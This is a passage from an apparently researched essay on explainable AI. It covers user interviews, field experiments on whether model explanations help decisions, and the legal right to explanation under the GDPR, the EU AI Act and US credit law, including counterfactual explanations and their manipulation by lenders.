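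The researchers then showed the 20 participants four kinds of explanation for real identifications, two of which were wrong. The explanations were mock-ups because the team had no access to Merlin's models. Participants preferred explanations that named or matched parts of the bird, because these resembled how a person would explain an identification. Fourteen hoped to get better at identifying birds themselves, while seven said they would use explanations to decide when to trust the app.

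This is a reasonable use for an explanation. But if Merlin recognised woodpeckers by the tree trunk, a faithful explanation would teach beginners a poor method, and they would learn more about birds from an unfaithful one that mentioned the red crown.

Several participants also wanted to know how to help the app. One asked about the heat maps, "Does it make you take a different photo?" A heat map can show that the app used the wing, but not that the user should wait until the bird turns sideways.

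### The questions that reach designers

Liao and colleagues arranged users' questions into a question bank. It covers a system's training data, output, performance and overall workings, and why it gave one answer and not another. It also covers what would happen if an input changed, what would produce a different answer, and how much could change without altering the answer. Of the 170 questions from users in the interviews, 124 fitted these categories. Some of the others concerned how the system changes over time or what its terms meant.

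Designers often ranked "why" and "why not" among the top categories of question, and both came up for every product. Users mostly asked them after something unexpected happened. One designer described a tool that predicted which clothes would sell. LIME could attribute a prediction of poor sales for a pair of trousers to their boot cut, but the user's next question was whether a skinny cut would sell better.

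Performance repeatedly ranked near the bottom, but the designers were mainly thinking of figures such as overall accuracy, so this need not conflict with the pathologists' interest in strengths and limitations. A doctor may have little use for "94% accurate" and still want to know that the tool is unreliable on poorly stained samples. The findings on confidence scores are harder to reconcile, because the designers repeatedly dismissed the scores as too hard to act on, while birdwatchers asked for them. A birdwatcher who sees a score of 40% can look again, whereas a manager may not know what to do with the same number.

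Questions about changing the inputs did not rank high either, and the designers recalled users asking only three. People may not ask for something they have never seen a product do. Designers thought that letting users change the inputs could be useful, for example so that a supply-chain manager could try different plans and compare their costs.

In supply chains, the reason for a prediction can also determine how a manager responds. If a storm will delay a delivery, the manager can do little, but a phone call might solve a smaller problem. PwC had the same hope for the customer who waited 47 minutes, and the same caution applies here.

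All 20 informants were IBM employees speaking on behalf of users, but they were frank about their employer's interests. Liao and colleagues report that product teams often worried that users would trust the AI too little, and wanted explanations to improve adoption. Some designers also feared that an explanation could put users off by revealing reasoning they considered wrong or outdated.

### Professionals who would rather ask a person

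DARPA's psychologists at IHMC interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. In *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) expected all of them to want explanations, and better ones than they usually got, but only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. One did not "care much about the details of the algorithms". Another had never fully understood a system but had worked with it enough to trust it.

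The consent form gave participants some encouragement to express interest in explanations. It mentioned that people sometimes call AI systems "black boxes" and said the research would help tailor explanations to people's jobs. Many participants still showed little interest, which makes the finding more credible, although the researchers had recruited them through their own contacts.

Those who did want to know more were often dissatisfied with what they received, which was either superficial or too technical. They wanted to know what data had gone into the system, whether those data suited the current situation, and how the system failed. They talked more about how a system worked in general than about why it had made a particular decision. By contrast, none of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported using explanations of a whole model outside research.

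Many professionals got their answers by experimenting with the system or asking someone. One sat next to the developers instead of going through the sales staff, because it was easier to ask developers "dumb questions". This person also learned from strangers' YouTube videos. Several distrusted vendors who had promised too much, and this affected how they judged the systems.

Doctors do this too. Kim and colleagues cite research by Elish and Watkins on Sepsis Watch, a hospital system that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nurses monitored the system, and physicians asked the nurses questions about it. Nurses can answer follow-up questions and know something about the patient, so they meet DARPA's standards for a good explanation interface.

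Some professionals needed to understand a system so they could explain it to others. One described the discomfort of giving a military commander an answer without knowing how the system had produced it. If an analyst has to report to her boss, an explanation that satisfies her may still be no use if she can't repeat it.

### Users' requests beside DARPA's questions and the vendors' promises

The table matches the main requests from these interviews with DARPA's six questions and with the benefits that consultancies and vendors promised.

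| What users want to know or have | Who wants it | DARPA's nearest question | Vendors' nearest promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the system is strong or weak | Pathologists, birdwatchers, AI professionals | When do you succeed? When do you fail? | Finding faults, mainly for developers |
| Whether to trust this output | Birdwatchers | When can I trust you? | Increasing use |
| Why the output is not what they expected | Users of IBM's products | Why did you do that? Why not something else? | Increasing use |
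| What to do next | Supply-chain managers | None | Suggesting profitable actions |
| How to give the system better input | Birdwatchers, clinicians who write notes for it | How do I correct an error? (in part) | None |
| Which data it learned from | AI professionals | None | None |
| How to do the task themselves | Birdwatchers | None | None |
| Somebody to ask | AI professionals, hospital doctors | None | None |

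DARPA's list holds up fairly well for one written before most of this research. But many users care more about when the system fails than about why it gave a particular answer. They may learn more about when it fails from documentation, practice cases and a conversation with a developer than from a score for each input.

The vendors' promises fit less well because they describe what the company gains. An employer may want staff to use a system more, whereas the staff want to know when to use it, which could mean using it less often. The table leaves out another promised benefit, avoiding legal trouble, because a different group raised it. Data scientists at financial firms told Bhatt and colleagues that every model had to pass an internal audit, and they hoped explanations would help.

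### Asking for an explanation and benefiting from one

Interviews are good at showing why an explanation doesn't fit a job. A laboratory experiment that asked people to accept or reject Merlin's answers would have missed the birdwatcher who wanted to take a better photograph. But when researchers choose 20 people for their variety, interviews can't establish how common a wish is. They also can't show that meeting it would help, since people may ask for something that leaves their decisions unchanged or makes them worse.

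Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a trial their group ran with Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Professional fraud analysts approved or declined past online purchases. The researchers already knew which purchases were fraudulent, so they could check the answers. All the analysts saw the purchase details and the model's score, and in some conditions they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a similar tool, Tree Interpreter.

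None of the three explanation methods improved the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone. This result is more relevant to business than an experiment with students, because the analysts knew the work and the data were real. An analyst can already see the purchase details, so if SHAP shows that an unusual delivery address raised the score, it may only direct her to something she would have checked anyway.

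In the group's second study, participants matched documents, a simplified version of finding suitable reviewers for a scientific paper. Most of those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse matches than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, SHAP did not clearly highlight a passage about rising river levels, the one detail that distinguished the right document from the others.

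The researchers then tried highlighting passages that were similar in the two documents, whether or not the model had used them. People did better with these highlights than with the standard explanations or the scores alone. The new method had an advantage over general-purpose tools because the researchers designed it for this task, and the participants were not real conference organisers. Still, the result is a good reason for a company to ask what information would help with the decision before asking how to explain the model.

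### A retailer whose staff did better with the opaque model

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) describe a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Employees decided how much stock to send to each shop, with recommendations from either an interpretable model or an opaque one. They accepted the opaque model's recommendations more readily and made better decisions with it. McKinsey's example of a sales team that ignored a black box implies the opposite, that staff will follow a model more readily if they understand it.

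The researchers' interviews with staff suggested why. Employees who could see how the interpretable model worked overestimated how well they understood a complicated problem, and overruled good recommendations. Staff found less to dispute in the opaque model, and they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it.

For example, an employee might see that a model bases its recommendation on last month's sales, remember that it rained for most of that month, and send more coats than recommended. Her reason is sensible, but the adjustment may still be too large. With an opaque model, she could not tell whether the recommendation already accounted for the rain.

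This is the reverse of overreliance, the problem that worried most of the laboratory researchers. It is also not a general reason to hide how models work, because the same deference would have lost the company money if the opaque model had been bad. The more useful lesson may be that their colleagues' involvement gave staff a reason to trust the model without having to understand its calculations, much as the professionals trusted a system because they trusted the engineer.

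### A factory that tested what the explanations suggested

The clearest commercial success comes from a semiconductor plant. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, wanted to reduce the number of faulty chips. A chip goes through many production steps, and the settings and measurements at each step can interact in ways that are hard to see in a simple chart. The researchers and the plant proceeded roughly as follows:

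1. They trained a model to predict the quality of the chips from the production data.
2. They used SHAP to estimate how much each production measurement contributed to the predictions.
3. They combined these scores into a measure of how important each production step was, and ranked the steps.
4. They chose changes to the steps that seemed to matter most.
5. They tried the changes in production and measured the results.

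The experiment reduced yield loss, the share of chips that the plant has to discard, by 21.7% compared with the average in the researchers' data. A plant that normally discarded 100 of every 1,000 chips would then discard about 78, leaving about 22 more to sell for much the same production cost. The ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence* identifies the factory as Hitachi Energy's in Lenzburg, Switzerland, and reports that one experiment cut the number of defective products by more than 50%. The two figures may refer to different trials or comparisons. Either reduction would be valuable, because poor quality takes up an average of 15% of operating costs in the industry, according to the ETH Board.

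SHAP worked here despite the same weakness it had with the phone company's customers. A high score for furnace temperature does not prove that the temperature damages chips. The furnace may run hotter on days when the plant uses material from a different supplier, and the material may be to blame. But an engineer who knows the process can look for such a cause, and if she misses it, the trial will show that lowering the temperature made no difference. Wasting a trial on a wrong idea is a small loss compared with the gain from a right one, which improves every later batch.

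A fraud analyst has no such opportunity, because she has to approve or decline the purchase in front of her and can't change the delivery address to see whether that makes the purchase legitimate. The engineers also used patterns from many chips to improve a process, so they did not need SHAP to be reliable for any single chip.

The plant compared its results with its own average, not with those of a second team of engineers choosing improvements without SHAP, so it is unclear how much of the gain the engineers could have achieved with their usual methods. The researchers argue, though, that those methods can overlook important causes of faults.

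## Laws and official guidance: who is owed an explanation

Laws on explanation mostly protect the people affected by a decision, whom DARPA's programme left out. In the European Union they can demand an explanation of some automated decisions, and in the United States a lender that rejects an applicant must give its reasons. The end users DARPA had in mind have less legal protection. They have to rely on official principles they cannot enforce, or on EU rules that do not apply yet.

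### The dispute over a European right

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly agrees. When the company relies on a contract or on the person's agreement, it must at least let them ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to their own data and, for these decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

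Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

Scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, expected that it would. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that lawmakers had mentioned explanation in a recital but left it out of the binding text. They thought Article 15 required only a general description of how a system works. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to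 Explanation*, argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

A lender could satisfy the narrow reading by telling every applicant that its model considers income and debt. The broad reading would require it to tell a refused applicant how the model used her income and debt.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The question reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, referred to as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

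CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that the company had broken the GDPR, and that decision became final. The company still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, ruled that she had been told enough.

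Dun & Bradstreet also seemed to have given her wrong information. The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, but in its actual assessment she had appeared unable to pay €10 a month.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

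In February 2025 the Court of Justice settled the main dispute by holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how, even if the calculation is complex. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The Vienna court could, however, accept an account of how far different data about CK would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

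The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a company that sends a sensible reason its model did not use has not complied. But by making the explanation easier to read than the expert's list, the Court also made it harder to check. With the formula and the values, CK could have hired somebody to recalculate her score. If the company tells her only that she would have passed at a different address, she has to trust it or persuade an authority to inspect the system.

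The ruling also limits trade secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. Companies that prefer an opaque model because it protects their "secret sauce" can still keep some of it from customers, but only as much as the authority or court allows.

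The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the Court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court. CK therefore had to go back to the court in Vienna more than five years after she had won a final decision. Few people would go that far over a contract worth €120 a year.

The right is also limited to fully automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled in December 2023 that a score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the score indicates. But if the loan officer really makes up her own mind, the applicant has no right under the GDPR to an explanation of the score's logic.

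The European Commission has proposed loosening these rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that criticises the proposal, says it would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Companies could call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. They could also refuse, delay or charge for access requests, on which CK's right depends, if they claim the requests are abusive or excessive.

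### What the AI Act adds, and when

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. This part of the law comes closest to addressing the end user in DARPA's programme.

Article 13 requires suppliers to design these systems so that deployers, meaning the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and when it may cause harm. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output and overrule it.

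These duties are closer to DARPA's questions about when a system succeeds and fails than to its question about why the system did something. A supplier could largely meet them with a good manual, for example by warning loan officers that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants. The pathologists who asked about an AI's known weaknesses before their first case would probably have welcomed such a manual.

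According to the text of *Article 86* on the AI Act Service Desk, an affected person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must affect her significantly, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European Consumer Organisation, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does. Article 86 would then mainly be useful where a person makes the decision with the help of a score.

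In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of Articles 13 and 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and to many countries not having set up the authorities they needed. Systems on the market before the new dates can stay there without meeting the requirements unless their design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an old scoring system for years.

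It is unclear whether anybody can use Article 86 yet. Lawmakers did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, according to the amended text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), written before the postponement, gives the same date for the right to explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article too.

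Even if the applicant is right, she may not know that she can ask for an explanation, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case is among the postponed rules. She may also have nobody to complain to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had still not appointed their supervisory authorities.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

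American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so the European argument about what counts as fully automated does not arise.

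The reasons themselves can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four are unlikely to help, and lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. It also leaves the lender some choice about how to pick the reasons. One method it accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Another compares her with people who only just passed. Here is an invented example in which the two methods disagree:

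| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 (10 more) | 24 (4 more) |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 17 (5 more) | 20 (8 more) |

Her main problem is her income if she is compared with all applicants, but her short credit history if she is compared with those who just passed. Both reasons are faithful to the scorecard, and the lender may give her either one first. SHAP's scores also depend on the comparison group, so a lender that replaces its scorecard with a black-box model and SHAP still has to choose one.

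The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the rule against many lenders, published two circulars on how it applies to complex algorithms. The first, from 2022, concerned lenders using AI in any aspect of their credit decisions, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The bureau said these lenders still had to give specific reasons and could not use the opacity of their technology as an excuse. In a footnote, it made essentially the same objection as Rudin, that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and warned that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

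The second circular, from 2023, dealt with lenders that choose reasons from the checklist in the bureau's sample forms. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. If it cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the withdrawals were not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing its guidance.

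The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. But they no longer have an official warning that using a complicated model does not excuse them. A court would probably still reach that conclusion, since the law makes no exception for complicated models. NCLC (2025), a centre for consumer lawyers, advises its readers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. The withdrawal is more likely to weaken enforcement, because an applicant who receives a vague reason can seldom tell that it is wrong.

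### Principles for the people who use the systems

Other American guidance has more to offer the end user, but she can't enforce it. In 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which companies may follow if they wish:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
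- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The third principle is faithfulness, which DARPA's list of measures had left out. Under the fourth, which goes beyond explanation, a system should flag cases it was not designed to handle. In the institute's example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. An analyst might gain more from a system that declines such cases than from one that explains why it thought the apple was a robin. The institute sets no minimum for any of the four principles, so two suppliers could both claim to follow them with products of very different quality.

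In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which was that its systems should be "traceable". This means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. This falls well short of DARPA's goal of a machine that explains itself. An armed service could make a drone traceable with test records, training courses and a well-kept design file, even if the drone never explained its decisions. Traceability may be the more realistic standard, and it would also help accident investigators.

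The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommended that DARPA return to the subject by leading a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness, together with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. The plan observed that engineers often can't explain why a large language model produced a particular output. This makes the model hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

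The reasoning is much the same as in 2016, but the problem is different. Gunning's teams tried to make a system's behaviour understandable to an analyst or operator. Interpretability research on language models mostly studies what happens inside the network, and it would first benefit the specialists who build and test the models. The plan did not mention the refused applicant when it discussed interpretability either.

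### What an affected person can do with an explanation

A loan applicant might use an explanation to correct a mistake in her file, improve her chances next time, find out whether the lender broke the law, or argue that the decision was wrong. She may need different information for each.

BEUC focuses on detecting violations, so it wants explanations to show, for instance, whether the company used biased data or whether the people supervising the system could really intervene. It also wants companies to explain without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse one. As a consumer group, BEUC naturally favours wide rights, but it has identified a real weakness in individual explanations. "Your debt was too high" helps an applicant check her file, but it doesn't reveal that the model underrates people of her age. A regulator could discover that by comparing the results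 of many applicants, which she has no way to do.

Researchers have mostly studied people affected by automated decisions by asking volunteers to imagine being in that position. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) described automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, and explained them in several styles. The style affected how just people thought the decisions were mainly when they could compare several styles. When they saw only one, the situation mattered more. A refused applicant gets one letter, so its style may do little to make the refusal seem fair. The style might still help her contest the refusal, but the experiments did not measure that.

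Celar and Byrne (2023) tested understanding more directly in *How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for AI Decisions in Familiar and Unfamiliar Domains*. In four experiments with 731 people, an AI judged cases about drink-driving or chemical safety. Some participants read why it had reached its decision (a causal explanation), and others read what would have changed it (a counterfactual explanation). People found the counterfactual explanations more helpful and made better decisions of their own with them, but they were no better at predicting the AI's decisions.

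This is modest support for counterfactual explanations. A more useful study would follow people who had really been refused and count how many later got a mistake corrected or a loan approved.

### The case for counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this approach for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what would have to change for a better result. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got it with £45,000.

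Counterfactuals are attractive mainly because nobody has to understand or publish the model's inner workings. Unlike LIME's approximation, a counterfactual is also certain to be true of the model once the lender has checked it by running the model again.

To find one, a program searches for an altered case x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case and y is the output the applicant wants, so the first part measures how far apart the two outputs are. The second part, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered case is from her real case, x. The program raises λ, the weight on the first part, until f(x′) is close enough to y. The result is roughly the smallest change that would have got her the loan.

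The "smallest" change needs a definition because income and years of employment are measured in different units. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies among people. Suppose an applicant would have succeeded with $6,000 more income or $4,000 less debt. If income typically varies by $20,000 and debt by $5,000, the changes measure 0.3 and 0.8, so the program recommends the extra income. But she may find it far easier to pay off $4,000 once than to raise her annual income by $6,000.

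The applicant can't become younger, and a better-paid job might reduce her years with the same employer, which could lower her score again. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) dealt with part of this problem in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* by searching only among changes that a person could make. For linear models, their method can also establish that no such change would alter the decision, which is more useful to the applicant than advice she can't follow.

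The lender's freedom to choose which reasons to give is harder to deal with. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that these methods give the decision-maker considerable power over what people learn. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have changed the result, a lender can mention only the income. The explanation would be true but would hide the fact the applicant most needed in order to suspect discrimination.

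A dishonest lender could go further by training a model to hide unequal treatment. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained models that appeared to offer different groups equally easy ways to reverse a decision. Slightly altering the input revealed much easier ways for one group, up to 20 times easier in some tests. An auditor who looked only at the counterfactuals for unaltered inputs would have missed this.

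Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals. This would help, but somebody would still have to select them. It would be better to let the applicant try out changes herself, as some of IBM's designers wanted for supply-chain managers. She could then test the effect of changing her postcode without waiting for the lender to raise it. The lender might reasonably object that people could use such a tool to copy or game the model. The lender could limit the number of tries, or give a regulator unlimited tries.

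A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee a loan. The applicant may spend a year paying off her debt and still be refused because the lender has replaced the model. Lawmakers could require a lender to honour its advice for a fixed period, but that would mean lending to some people whom the new model classifies as bad risks.

### Does the law demand explainable AI products?

Vendors use compliance as a sales argument, with some justification, but the duties differ so much that "regulation requires explainable AI" is not a good reason to buy any particular product.

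| Duty | Who benefits | What could satisfy it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | People subject to fully automated decisions | A plain account of how the company used their data, or of what would have changed the result | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and the staff who oversee a system | Clear instructions, known limitations, the power to overrule | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
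| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected persons, including those whose case a human decided | A plain account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear whether it can be used yet |
| US credit law | Refused applicants | Specific and accurate principal reasons | In force, but the bureau has withdrawn its circulars on algorithms |

A lender with a readable scorecard can meet the American duty by looking up where the applicant lost points, and can explain the same scorecard to a European applicant in a short letter. Neither task requires LIME, SHAP or a governance platform. Much of what Articles 13 and 14 require is documentation, training and authority for the people in charge.

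Human review can replace only some of the explanation a company owes. If a loan officer considers a case carefully and makes the decision herself, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not apply. But an American lender must still give its reasons, and a European lender may still owe an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. The experiments on overreliance also suggest that many reviewers would accept a wrong score, in which case the review would do more for the company's formal compliance than for the applicant.

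The vendors' argument is strongest for a lender that insists on a black box, because feature attribution may be the cheapest way to get the reasons it has to give. But those reasons must be the ones the model used, and the lender remains responsible if the software gets them wrong. Before buying, the lender should ask the vendor to show how often the reasons in the letters match how the model's decisions change when someone alters those inputs. If the vendor can't, the lender may find it cheaper to replace the model.
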